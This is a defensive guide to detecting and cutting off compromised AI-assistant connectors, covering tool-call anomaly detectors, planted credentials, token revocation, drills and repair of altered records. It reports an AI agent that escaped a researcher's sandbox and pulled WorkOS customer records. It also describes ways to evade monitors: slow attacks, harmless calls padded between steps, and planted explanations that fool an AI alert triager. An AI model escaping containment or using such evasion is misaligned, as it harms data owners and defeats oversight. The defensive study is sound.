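An odd sequence of calls can be a sign of misuse. One method tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) flags an event that doesn't usually follow the previous two. For example, the assistant might normally read a ticket, look up the customer and then draft a reply, so an export at the third step would be suspicious. The firm has to separate the calls by task first, because the assistant works for many people at once.

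For each call that the ticket system logged under the connector's identity, the firm looks for a matching request from the assistant in the preceding seconds. A call without one may be a sign of misuse. One request may cause several calls, and the vendor may run background jobs, so the firm needs to learn from the vendor which extra calls to expect. In case A, none of the thief's calls should have a matching request. To escape detection, the thief would have to read or change the same tickets as the assistant at the same moments.

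#### Planted credentials

The firm can also plant a credential that no legitimate program would use, such as a password for an account with no permissions. Any attempt to log in with it sets off an alert. A closed ticket is a good place for one, because the assistant works only on open tickets. The Drift attacker searched stolen support cases for working keys, and a planted key might have drawn attention to the theft.

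If the firm adds 10 planted credentials to the 200 real ones in its tickets, a thief who tries 20 of the 210 at random has a 64% chance of using at least one planted credential, and a thief who tries them all is certain to use one. Each planted credential should be unique so that the alert also identifies the ticket it came from.

Planted credentials produce few false alerts, though a staff member or a security scanner may occasionally try one. They trigger an alert only when someone uses them, not when someone copies them, so they may miss a thief who only wants customer data. The firm can cover this case by planting a whole closed ticket and flagging any attempt to read it, if the ticket system logs reads.

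### Why most alerts are false

Honest calls far outnumber an attacker's, so even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts. If a rule flags 0.1% of honest calls, the firm's 20,000 calls a day produce 20 false alerts a day, or 7,300 a year. If an attacker makes 100 calls a day for ten days and the rule catches 30% of them, it produces 300 true alerts, about 4% of the year's total. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend over 1,200 hours a year on the false ones and might stop reading them carefully before the attack came.

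Daily counts for each connector show a useful pattern that is missing from the yearly figure. On each day of the attack, the firm gets 50 alerts instead of 20, and all 30 extra alerts concern the same connector. If the three connectors share the honest calls equally, each normally has about 7 false alerts a day, while the attacked connector has about 37 alerts in total.

The firm can therefore group alerts by identity and open a case only when one connector has at least 20 alerts in a day. The attack would almost certainly produce a case on its first day. The firm should also expect some false cases every year, because a software update can make hundreds of legitimate calls look strange at once. If false alerts were independent, legitimate traffic would produce a case only about once in 40 years.

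Combining signals also helps, but the benefit depends on how often honest calls set off both:

| Rule | False alerts a year | True alerts from the attack | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 7,300 | 300 | 4% |
| Two equally accurate signals on the same call, fully independent | 7 | 90 | 92% |
| The same two signals, if the second also flags 10% of the first one's false alerts | 730 | 90 | 11% |

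The firm should choose signals with different causes. The same update may cause both a new permission and an odd sequence, but it is less likely to change the source address.

Canale combines signals into a risk score for each identity. A signal with weight w changes the risk r to:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The weight w is the signal's score s, reduced if the rule fires often. In the version Canale recommends, w = s / (1 + f/10), where f is the number of times the rule fires each day. With a score of 0.9, the firm's rule with 20 false alerts a day would have a weight of 0.3, while a new-address rule that fires once every ten days would have a weight of 0.89. Together they raise the risk from zero to 0.92, well above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7.

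Canale tested such methods on simulated logs of a large cloud company under 26 types of attack. Fixed patterns applied to single events detected 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alerts a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, they detected only 1%. Combining signals by identity detected 49% with at most ten false alerts a day. A version that also used better-tuned rules and passed risk between linked identities detected 65% with at most one false alert a day.

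These are best-case figures, because the simulation supplied every log and every link between them. With a full system that included an AI model, Canale found only 17% of attacks whose types were left out of the tuning. On real login records from a single source, the methods found the testers' simulated attacks within the ten-alert limit only once.

An AI model can also sort alerts, but it shouldn't be able to close every alert on its own. In Canale's tests, a model dismissed 90% of the false alerts but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when the attackers had written innocent explanations into fields they controlled. The firm's tickets consist largely of such fields, so its most serious alerts should go straight to a person.

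### ChainWatch and other detectors for tool calls

*ChainWatch* (July 2026) proposes a program that would sit between the MCP client and its servers and detect attacks that consist of a suspicious sequence of calls that each look harmless. It would turn each call into 20 numbers that describe, for example, the type of tool, the sensitivity of the inputs and the time since the previous call. A statistical model would then assign the call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the available tools to sending data out.

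Five rules would examine the last ten calls. One would block a call that sends out sensitive data read within the previous five calls. Another would warn staff when the sequence skips ahead by two or more stages.

Narayan and colleagues traced five published attacks through the design by hand, including the WhatsApp demonstration and the theft from private GitHub repositories. At least one rule would fire in each. But they chose the input values for illustration and haven't built the system or run it on data, so they have no detection or false-alarm rates. The WhatsApp example also contradicts the design, because the paper reports a critical alert when the only rule that fires should give a warning.

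The firm would find the rule about reading and sending especially hard to use, because its assistant reads customer data and emails replies all day. An attacker who knew the rule could put six harmless calls between the two steps. ChainWatch would also miss case A, because the thief's calls don't pass through the client.

Two other studies from 2026 do report measurements. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions and measured how often they ranked an attacked session above a normal one. Guessing would give 50%. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the inputs scored 64%. With the text of the inputs and responses, the same kind of detector scored 92%, and the best detector scored 97.5%.

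The best detector caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of normal ones. If the firm's 20,000 daily calls formed 2,000 sessions, the detector would raise about 140 false alerts a day. Another detector caught 37% of the sessions in which attackers had altered only the inputs.

Zavrak also found that how researchers split their data between training and testing can make a detector look much better than it is. The detector without access to the text scored 90% when the same tasks appeared in both sets, but 64% on new tasks. A buyer should ask a vendor whether its figures come from tests on new tasks.

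*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared two approaches on simulated sessions of 12 users. Detectors that learned users' habits caught 12% to 24% of the calls made after another person took over a session, while flagging 5% of legitimate calls, which would mean 1,000 false alerts a day at the firm. The other approach compared each call with a plan made from the user's request. It caught 76% of the calls caused by hostile text, but did no better than chance on takeovers, because the plan was then based on the intruder's own request.

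No single detector catches every kind of misuse. Matching the calls the ticket system receives to the assistant's requests helps detect stolen tokens, and checking calls against what the user asked for helps detect hostile text. A new address or device is probably a better clue to a stolen session.

### The WorkOS incident, October 2026

A breach at the login-software company WorkOS shows that an intruder can go unnoticed for a long time before the volume of activity reveals the breach. The intruder got in through an internal sales tool rather than an AI assistant's connector, but the tool had similar reach because it combined data from the company's customer records, support and messaging systems.

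According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the first confirmed access came on 25 October. The tool's API was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. The tool also had no limit on the rate of requests, which allowed the intruder to retrieve records in bulk on 30 October. An employee then noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and the company traced the queries back to the tool, but by then the bulk retrieval had ended.

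The intruder was an AI agent. A security researcher contacted WorkOS after its first announcement and explained that the agent had escaped from a test environment. An outside forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against the logs. The data included contact details and excerpts from sales and support conversations, and the researcher confirmed deleting it. WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence of access to the company's production services.

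A volume alert could have sped up the discovery on 30 October, but it might not have fired in the five days before. A new-address alert or a first-use alert on the developer credential might have worked on 25 October. WorkOS is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns and regularly tests its internet-facing systems with the same attack software, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026).

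### Attacks that monitoring may miss

An attacker can stay below a volume threshold by working slowly. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) lists such "low-and-slow" attacks among the threats that monitoring has to address. An attacker making 10 calls a day would add only about three alerts to the connector's usual seven, for a total of about 10, far below the 20 needed to open a case.

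A thief who reads only 10 tickets a day would need almost 14 years to copy all 50,000. But a search for "password" could find many of the 200 secrets in a single call, so the firm should log search terms too.

Risk scores that fade quickly also favour slow attackers. Canale's scores halve every six hours, so a signal from two days ago has almost no effect. The firm could keep a second score that halves every month. It should also have the connector's owner approve the baseline and any change to it. If the baseline updates itself, an attacker can gradually increase activity until it looks normal, and the baseline will include the attacks of a connector that was hostile from the start.

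ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that detectors tuned to normal behaviour often fail when an attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs. This catches an attacker who bypasses the agent, but not one who manipulates it, because the agent's reported requests then match the logged calls.

Missing logs are a more basic problem. A ticket system may record changes but not reads, omit the token identifier, or deliver its logs hours late. Before connecting anything, the firm should ask the provider for a sample log of one read and one write. If the sample lacks the source address or doesn't show reads, the firm can't detect the copying in case A from that log. A gateway that holds the ticket token would give the firm its own record of every call, but only if the ticket system rejects the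 token from anywhere else.

### The privacy cost of detailed records

Zavrak's results suggest that detectors need the text of calls to recognise some attacks. At 5 kilobytes per call, the firm would store only about 37 gigabytes a year, but the log would contain copies of customers' messages and any passwords in them. A thief who reached the log store could read these without the ticket token. The log would also show in detail how each support worker spends the day.

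A reasonable middle ground is to keep the basic record of each call for a year and the full text for 30 days, encrypted, with a second person's approval required to open it. The firm can run a text-based detector as each call happens and keep only the detector's score. It should store parameters such as ticket numbers as keyed hashes, because anyone could reverse an ordinary hash by trying all 50,000 numbers.

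However, investigators would lose the text of older calls. If the firm discovered an attack after two months, it could see which operations had run and how many records each had returned, but not the wording of the early searches.

### A drill to measure time to detection

The firm can find out how quickly it would notice case A by imitating it in a drill. The tester needs a token for the ticket connector's account, limited to test tickets with invented customers. The staff who handle alerts shouldn't know about the drill, but one manager should know and be able to stop it.

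1. Read one test ticket from a computer outside the firm. This should set off the new-address signal and match no request from the assistant.
2. On another day, read 500 test tickets in a few minutes from an address the connector normally uses.
3. From the same address, read 10 test tickets a day for ten days.
4. Try to log in with a planted credential from a closed test ticket.
5. Put a harmless instruction in an open test ticket that leads the assistant to email the tester. If the assistant doesn't follow it, record the attempt as untested rather than detected.

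For each attempt, the tester records when the call happened, when its log entry arrived, when the alert appeared and when a person recognised the call as unauthorised. The time to detection runs from the first time to the last, and the times in between show where the delay comes from. If the ticket system delivers its logs every six hours, for example, a better alert rule won't help much.

The tester should report missed attempts separately instead of leaving them out of the average. A few successes are also weak evidence, because even if staff detect five out of five similar attempts, the true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

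A thief can copy the tickets in minutes, before staff could realistically detect the theft. The firm should therefore base its target for detection time on the damage that continues after the copying. If staff noticed the compromise in case A after one day instead of ten, they would have to separate the thief's writes from about 300 legitimate ones instead of 3,000.

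## Cutting off a compromised connector

Once staff recognise that someone is misusing a connector, they have to remove the attacker's access without destroying the evidence of what the attacker did. Their main tool is revocation, which makes a grant, token or certificate stop working before it expires. Revocation can take an hour or more to work fully, and it doesn't disable passwords the attacker has already copied.

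### The first hours

In most cases, staff should work in this order:

1. Preserve the logs. Stop automatic deletion, start an export from each system, and save the grant's details, including its scopes and who approved it.
2. Block the connector's writes in the outside system.
3. Revoke the grant and its refresh tokens.
4. End live sessions, including workers' logins to the assistant and any connections still open.
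5. Disable the connector's workload identity, so that it can't obtain new certificates.
6. Replace every secret the connector could read.

Exporting the logs comes first because later steps can remove evidence. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* explains that a revoked grant can disappear from the list a server shows the user, so staff might not be able to check afterwards what it covered. Starting the exports should take minutes, and staff don't need to wait for them to finish. Blocking writes comes next because it prevents further damage to records and is easy to undo if the alarm is false.

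Staff must revoke the grant before the sessions, because a thief who still had the refresh token could replace any access token they cancelled. They should keep the connector's workload identity until its tokens are revoked, since the connector may need that identity to ask the authorization server to revoke them. A certificate already issued works until it expires, so staff should also remove the connector's permissions at the database. They should replace secrets last, because this takes hours and a thief who could still read tickets might see the new ones.

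NHIMG's *What should organisations do when an IDE extension or MCP server becomes suspicious?* recommends the reverse order, revoking access before preserving logs. That is better if the attacker is already copying data, because a few queries can copy every ticket. With two people available, the firm can do both at once.

Other situations also justify a different order. In case B, hostile code is running on the firm's own machine, so staff should cut the machine's network access first. They should then pause the virtual machine, because shutting it down would erase its memory. If an attacker is already using a password found in a ticket, someone should replace that password immediately.

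### Why access can continue after revocation

Changing the account's password may not help, because a connector with an OAuth grant doesn't use the password. Google makes an exception for tokens that can access mail, which it revokes when the password changes, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. When Google announced this policy in 2016, it excluded marketplace apps and Apps Script, its tool for automating office documents, according to its *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*. Notebookcheck reports that grants for Drive, contacts and calendars survive a password change. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* confirms this for grants that cover only a calendar.

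Revoking the refresh token may also leave an access token working. The IETF standard requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Many outside systems check an access token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. Such a token can stay valid even after an administrator disables the account (API Evangelist, 2026). *Revoking Access*, a guide to OAuth, suggests either blocking renewals and waiting for the token to expire, or sending the outside system a list of revoked tokens to check.

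A success reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the token has stopped working, and the only reliable check is to try the token again. AuthHero's *RFC 7009* states that its login server returns a success code when asked to revoke an access token, but never looks the token up. Even where revocation works, it may reach some servers later than others, according to Lodderstedt.

### Case A after the theft is discovered

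Suppose staff discover the theft of the ticket token at 0:00. Access tokens last an hour, and the ticket system accepts them until they expire. In the worst case, the thief renews the access token just before staff revoke the grant at 0:30. Four people then replace the 200 secrets found in the tickets, taking ten minutes per secret.

| Time | Action | What the thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Staff recognise the theft | Read and change all 50,000 tickets indefinitely; use the 200 secrets |
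| 0:10 | Staff save the grant's details and start the log exports | The same |
| 0:20 | An administrator makes the connector's account read-only | Read all the tickets indefinitely; use the secrets |
| 0:30 | The administrator revokes the grant and refresh tokens | Read all the tickets until 1:30; use the secrets |
| 0:40 | Staff end login sessions | The same, because the thief is using a token and not a login |
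| 0:50 | Staff reach the workload identity step | The same, because the vendor runs this connector and the firm has no identity to disable |
| 1:30 | The last access token expires | Use any secrets that staff have not replaced |
| 9:10 | Staff replace the last secret | Use the customer data already copied |

The write block at 0:20 works only if the ticket system checks the account's permissions on every call. If the system relies on the scopes in the token, the thief can keep changing tickets until 1:30. If it does check the account, the administrator could suspend the account at 0:20 and stop the thief from reading as well as writing.

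The secrets stay exposed for much longer than the tickets, so staff should start with the secrets that open the most important systems. The firm can't replace its customers' passwords, so it has to warn those customers, and any delay gives the thief more time. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that in the Drift breach, Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after the tokens were revoked, and that its stolen support cases contained 104 API tokens.

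### Who can revoke access

| Who | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Disconnect the connector and remove the grant from their own account | Can't act for colleagues |
| Administrator of the outside account | Revoke grants and block the application for the whole organisation | Controls only accounts the organisation manages |
| AI provider | End sessions and stop using the tokens it stores | Can't disable a stolen copy unless the outside service accepts its revocation request |
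| Connector vendor | Switch off the connector and ask for revocation of all its tokens | May not know about the theft |
| Outside service | Reject the connector's tokens for every customer | May not know which customers' tokens the thief has |

In case A, the firm's ticket administrator can probably cut off the connector fastest. The firm should find out before an incident who has permission to do this and who can act at night.

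Revoking an application's access doesn't stop a user from approving it again, so 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* recommends also blocking the application. Google's *Manage data access for admin-installed Marketplace apps* tells administrators to also uninstall apps that work in Google Chat, because revoking their access doesn't stop people from using them there.

Some organisations manage connectors through an identity provider, a central service for employee logins. Removing an employee from that service also removes their access to Claude's managed connectors, but Anthropic notes that existing sessions last until the access token expires or someone revokes it.

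### The theft of Claude sessions, August 2026

In late August 2026, Anthropic began signing some users out of Claude because thieves had copied their login sessions. The thieves used infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and browser cookies. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) lists six such programs, including Lumma, which is suspected of having started the Context.ai breach. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because a session cookie shows that the user has already logged in.

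Anthropic cancelled the sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. Its email described thieves using up victims' Claude allowances and did not mention connectors. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) gives free use of paid accounts as the likely motive. But someone logged in as a user could also have asked Claude to read that user's connected mail.

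Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* found that Anthropic's servers store the connector tokens and add them to each request, so the tokens were not in the cookies. Ending the stolen session therefore ends that thief's use of the connectors, even if the grants remain. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* states that a web session lasts 28 days and renews with use, so without a sign-out, a thief could stay logged in indefinitely. Users have to separately remove tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

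Before signing out, an affected user should save the list of sessions, which shows each session's device, approximate location and last update, according to Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*. The user should then remove the malware, because logging in again on an infected computer would give the thief a new cookie. A user who can't clean the computer quickly should sign out from a different one.

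The number of stolen sessions in circulation is hard to estimate. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a free collection of data from 5,871 infected computers and found 561 Anthropic session tokens, of which 164 had not expired. Okta went by expiry dates, so the 164 may include sessions that Anthropic had already cancelled.

#### What Google administrators can see

For accounts an organisation manages, Google documents a list that shows Google Workspace administrators which applications have accessed the organisation's data, with their scopes and number of users. Administrators can block an application there. They can also restrict a service such as Gmail, which revokes the tokens of every application they haven't marked as trusted. For a single user, Google's reference page *Method* describes a command that administrators' programs can use to delete all the tokens the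 user has issued to one application. Reports that administrators could not see or revoke some connector grants are therefore only partly right.

The list has gaps, though. A new application typically takes 24 to 48 hours to appear, so an administrator investigating a grant made the same morning may not find it. An employee can also connect a personal Gmail account to a work Claude account, and the company's Google administrator has no control over that grant.

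A grant may also belong to the wrong Claude account. Bold Security showed that an employee could connect the company's Slack to a personal Claude account. Slack receives the same application identifier for every Claude user, so it can't distinguish personal accounts from company ones. If Google also receives only one identifier, the company's Google administrators can revoke all of an employee's Claude grants but not just the one held by the personal account.

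Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a setting that blocks such connections for Gmail, Slack and 19 other connectors. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* warns that the setting leaves existing connections in place and doesn't notify administrators of blocked attempts. An organisation that turns it on after an incident still has to revoke the old grants at Google or Slack. Individual users should remove a Google connection in both Claude and their Google account. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* gives separate steps for each.

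### Revocation signals between services

A service that detects a stolen session can warn other services. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for these warnings. The sender delivers a signed message that identifies the user or session and describes what happened, and the receiver decides whether to end access. Okta's products use these signals to reassess sessions, and its Universal Logout lets administrators end a user's sessions in several applications at once. Google has a similar system that alerts connected services if someone hijacks an account, but each service must opt in, and an ordinary password change doesn't trigger an alert.

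Microsoft's version can end access before a token expires. Everywan lists the five events that trigger it: disabling or deleting an account, changing its password, turning on multi-factor authentication, revoking all its refresh tokens, and detecting a high risk for the user. Malware on the user's computer isn't on the list, so it leads to an early cutoff only if another system assigns the user a high risk score because of it or an administrator acts.

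Kolhe, who works for Okta, argues that the Drift breach showed the need for shared signals, because each customer's systems independently went on accepting the stolen tokens. Signals would have spread the warning faster once someone had discovered the theft, but they could not have helped in the days before that.

### Stopping all access or only writes

If the three connectors share the firm's 20,000 daily calls equally, the ticket connector handles about 280 an hour, of which 12 or 13 are writes. Stopping all access for an hour would interrupt all 280 calls. Blocking only writes would delay about a dozen updates, which workers could make by hand in about 12 minutes. If the firm had nine false alarms a year, each lasting an hour, stopping all access would interrupt about 2,500 calls, while blocking only writes would interrupt about 110.

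But a write block doesn't stop copying, which can't be undone, so the firm should limit how long it relies on one. If it has one weak signal, such as an unusual number of updates, it should block writes and give staff 30 minutes to investigate. It should stop all access if they can't explain the signal by then, or immediately if the ticket system shows bulk reads or calls from an unknown address with no matching request. For a connector whose failure could injure someone, such as one that schedules hospital treatment, the firm would need a tested manual procedure before it could safely stop all access.

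Where staff apply the block also matters. Anthropic lets an organisation's owners block a connector's write tools for everyone while leaving its read tools on. This block stops an attacker who is steering the assistant, but not the thief in case A.

Staff may also mistake a deliberate block for a fault. OpenAI reported an incident in which write actions for some ChatGPT connectors were accidentally switched off, and it told administrators they could turn them back on manually. An administrator who remembered that advice might do the same during a real attack, so the block should carry a visible note naming the person who can lift it.

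### Conditions for reconnecting

NHIMG advises approving a connector again only after the organisation has fixed its permissions, provenance and logging. For the invented firm's ticket connector, this means:

- The vendor has explained how the thief got the token and has closed that route. If it can't explain, the firm should connect only through its own gateway.
- The old access and refresh tokens both fail when someone tries them from another computer.
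- The new grant covers only open tickets.
- Staff have replaced the firm's exposed secrets and warned the customers whose secrets were in the tickets.
- The ticket system's logs show reads and source addresses, and a test call from a new address produces an alert.

The connector should return with read access only. The firm can restore write access after checking the altered tickets, because new updates before then would make the thief's changes harder to identify. For the mail connector in case B, the firm also needs a clean machine, a verified package and a new workload identity.

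### A timed revocation drill

The drill measures how long a thief would keep access while staff follow their normal procedure. It needs a test account for the ticket connector, limited to invented tickets, and a second computer with copies of its tokens.

1. Put a password for an empty test account in one of the tickets. Set the second computer to read a ticket and add a note every ten seconds.
2. Tell the person on call that someone has stolen the ticket token, and start the clock. The usual administrator should not take part, so that the drill shows whether anyone else has the necessary permissions.
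3. Let staff work through the six steps. Record when the second computer's first write fails and when its first read fails.
4. After staff report that they have revoked the grant, try to redeem the copied refresh token with the connector's own client credentials. It should fail.
5. Try the old password from the test ticket. It should fail too.
6. Reconnect the test account under the conditions above and send a normal request.

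If the target is the case A timeline, writes should fail within 20 minutes and reads within 90. If reads continue longer, either staff revoked the grant late or the access token lasts more than an hour. Staff can tell which from the recorded times.

The drill should leave a file that an auditor can check without interviewing anyone. It should contain the exported logs with their digests, the grant's details from before and after revocation, and a record of who took each action and when. The second computer's record should show the last successful and first refused calls for both reading and writing. A list of exposed secrets should give each secret's owner, when it was replaced, and the result of trying the old value.

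## Reconciling records after a compromise

The attacker's changes remain after staff cut off a compromised connector. The hypothetical firm's tickets may contain false contact details, and its systems may contain an extra key that would let the attacker back in. State reconciliation means comparing the actual permissions or records with a trusted statement of what they should be, and correcting the differences.

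The firm can write down in advance what its permissions and settings should be, but no file lists what 50,000 tickets should contain today. For business records like these, it has to work out the right values from logs and backups, which is slower and sometimes leaves doubt.

### Comparing permissions with an approved registry

An approved registry lists every connector, key, grant and setting that the organisation has authorised, with the correct value of each. After a compromise, the organisation should compare the registry with the live systems before reconnecting anything.

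| Difference | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Live, but not in the registry | A key created during the attack | Save its details, then disable it |
| In the registry, but not live | A log export that someone switched off | Switch it on again and find out when it stopped |
| Live, with a different value | A connector's account that can open closed tickets again | Restore the approved value |

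In case B, the mail connector's package also counts as a difference, and the firm replaces it with a verified version.

A control loop continuously compares the approved state with the actual state and corrects any difference. Kubernetes manages running programs this way. If an administrator declares that three copies of a program should run and one crashes, Kubernetes starts another. A loop that checked permissions every five minutes would leave an unapproved key working for about five minutes instead of until the next quarterly review. The loop has to fetch the full list of live keys and grants, because checking only for the approved ones would miss any extras.

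#### When the loop does harm

An automatic loop can undo the staff's emergency measures. Suppose an administrator makes the ticket connector's account read-only during case A, but the registry still lists write access. Within five minutes the loop would restore write access, and the thief could change tickets again. Staff should therefore update the registry first or pause the loop. It is also safer to let the loop remove access automatically but require a person's approval before it adds any.

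An attacker who can edit the registry can make the loop keep restoring the attacker's key. The firm should store the registry where no connector can write to it and require two people to approve each change.

The loop can also destroy evidence. If it deletes an unknown account immediately, investigators may never learn who created the account or what it could do. The loop should instead copy the account's details to the log store and disable the account. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and the same rule suits the loop's deletions.

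### Tracing each write to a request

Repairing business records takes seven steps:

1. Fix the time window. It starts when the attacker could first have used the credential and ends when the attacker could no longer write.
2. Choose a trusted baseline, usually the last backup from before the window.
3. Collect every write in the window from the outside system's own log.
4. Match each write to an authorised request.
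5. Classify each write as legitimate, hostile or unknown.
6. Reverse the hostile writes, or compensate for those that staff can't reverse.
7. Check the records and decisions that depended on a hostile write.

The start of the window is often uncertain, as the conflicting dates for the Vercel intrusion show. When in doubt, the firm should choose the earlier backup. This means extra matching, but a backup made after the true start would put the attacker's writes into the baseline, and the firm would treat them as correct.

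The backup must also be one the attacker could not alter. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks on an agent's own files. Backups the agent could access were enough to repair ordinary corruption, but only protected storage survived an attack that also destroyed those backups. With protected storage, the researchers recovered the exact original files after all eight attacks.

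#### The 3,000 writes in case A

The ticket system's log shows 3,000 writes under the connector's identity during the ten days. That is the connector's usual total, because the assistant happened to make fewer writes than normal, so a volume alert would not have fired.

| Class | Writes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 2,700 | The assistant's log contains a matching request |
| Hostile | 240 | No matching request, and the call came from the thief's address |
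| Unknown | 60 | No matching request, but the call came from the vendor's address |

The 60 unknown writes may come from the vendor's background jobs, from requests missing from the assistant's log, or from a thief working inside the vendor's systems. If they were hostile at the same rate as the other writes, about five would be hostile. The true number is probably higher, because none of the 60 matches a logged request.

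The firm should ask the vendor for its job records and have a person review any writes those records don't explain. If nobody can confirm a write that changed a contact address or approved a refund, the firm should reverse it. It can leave an unexplained change to a ticket's label in place and mark it for later review.

Some of the 2,700 matched writes may still be harmful, because the thief could have steered the assistant by changing the text of an open ticket. The firm should list every task in which the assistant read a ticket after the thief had changed it, and review what the assistant wrote during those tasks.

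#### Missing logs

If the assistant's log were missing for two of the ten days, about 540 legitimate writes would have no matching request. The unknown group would grow from 60 to 600 writes, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 50 hours instead of five.

*REVISE* (2026) measured a similar effect in automated workflows that had to change course partway through. With complete records of which steps depended on which, the system redid 50% of the active work. With half the records, it redid 82%, and with none, it redid everything.

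If the ticket system's own log is missing, the firm can only compare the baseline with the current tickets. This shows which fields differ, but not who changed them or how often.

### Restoring a snapshot or reversing single writes

The quickest repair is to restore the whole ticket system from the baseline, but this also removes everyone else's work:

| | Whole snapshot | Selective reversal |
|---|---|---|
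| Hostile writes removed | 240 | 240, if the classification is right |
| Legitimate connector writes lost | 2,700 | None, if the classification is right |
| Unknown writes | All 60 removed | A person decides |
| Staff time | 45 hours to re-enter the lost writes, at one minute each | 25 hours to review 300 writes, at five minutes each |

Restoring the snapshot would also erase whatever customers and staff had entered without the connector. If 100 new tickets arrived each day, going back ten days would erase 1,000 of them. Restoring a snapshot is still the better choice if nearly all the writes are hostile, or if so many logs are missing that nobody can tell hostile writes from legitimate ones.

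*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared two ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. One restores the whole file, and the other is a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. In eight tests, someone else edited the file after the agent did. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. The merge removed the agent's change and kept the later edit in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. The researchers made the edits one after another, so the tests don't show what happens if someone edits a file during the repair.

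#### One ticket with a later legitimate edit

Suppose the thief changed two fields of a ticket on day 4, and a worker changed one of them again on day 6:

| Event | Contact address | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted baseline | Customer's | Normal |
| Thief's write, day 4 | Thief's | Low |
| Worker's write, day 6 | Thief's | High |
| After restoring the snapshot | Customer's | Normal |
| After selective reversal | Customer's | High |

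Selective reversal uses a conditional update, which restores a field's old value only if the field still contains the thief's value. The update restores the customer's contact address because the thief's address is still there, but it leaves the priority alone because the worker has since changed it. Waghmare and Sufi tried such updates on a small database. The updates repaired the altered row even after someone had edited a different row, but changed nothing if someone had since edited the altered row.

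*Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, states the principle that undoing an old write should have no effect if someone later rewrote the same place. But the later value may depend on the hostile one. If the thief raised a customer's credit from $20 to $200 and a worker then added $5, the record shows $205. The right value is $25, which appears in neither the log nor the baseline. A person should therefore check every field that someone else edited after the thief did.

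If the thief changed one field twice, staff should reverse the newer change first. If they start with the older one, the conditional update will do nothing because the field still holds the newer value.

### Making corrections safe to run twice

If the ticket system's reply to a correction gets lost, the correction program may repeat a change that already went through. If 5% of the replies to 240 corrections got lost, 12 corrections would run twice. Repeating a conditional update is harmless because the thief's value is already gone, but repeating a refund or an apology does harm.

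An operation is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it. The firm can give each correction a unique key, such as the log number of the hostile write it reverses, and the receiving system can skip any correction whose key it has already processed. The correction program should also have its own identity, so that anyone reading the log can tell its repairs from the connector's writes and the thief's.

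*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle a lost reply in simulated business systems. Two small open models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. In trials where they could do the task, they recovered from a lost reply only 47% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated an effect in 53% of all trials.

Sending a key with each call lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 systems checked the keys. When the researchers made every system check them, in tests with two commercial models, recovery rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates stopped. The firm should therefore ask its ticket vendor whether the ticket system checks keys, since sending them achieves little unless the system does.

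Changes interrupted halfway were much harder to repair. In four multi-step tasks, neither retries nor keys led to any recoveries. Checking the state before trying again worked 26% of the time, and all of those successes came from one task, where the agent could see the unfinished change and had a way to complete it. The firm can avoid most of these failures by correcting one record at a time and reading it back before moving on.

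### Sent mail and other irreversible effects

Compensation is a further action that leads to an acceptable result when nobody can restore the original state. The right action depends on what the attacker did:

| Effect | Correction |
|---|---|
| Changed field | Conditional update |
| Ticket closed by the thief | Reopen it and answer the customer |
| Refund paid | Ask the payment provider to reverse it, and record the loss if it can't |
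| Email sent | Send a correction to the same people |
| Customer data copied | Tell the customers and replace any exposed secrets |

The last two corrections don't undo anything, because the recipients have already seen the information. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 MCP tools by how far someone could reverse their effects. Their draft labels mark 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI help, raising the severity rating for 67 and lowering it for six, so the draft labels may understate how hard the effects are to reverse.

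Repairs are also harder while other programs are changing the same data, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. This is another reason to keep the ticket connector read-only until staff have finished the repairs.

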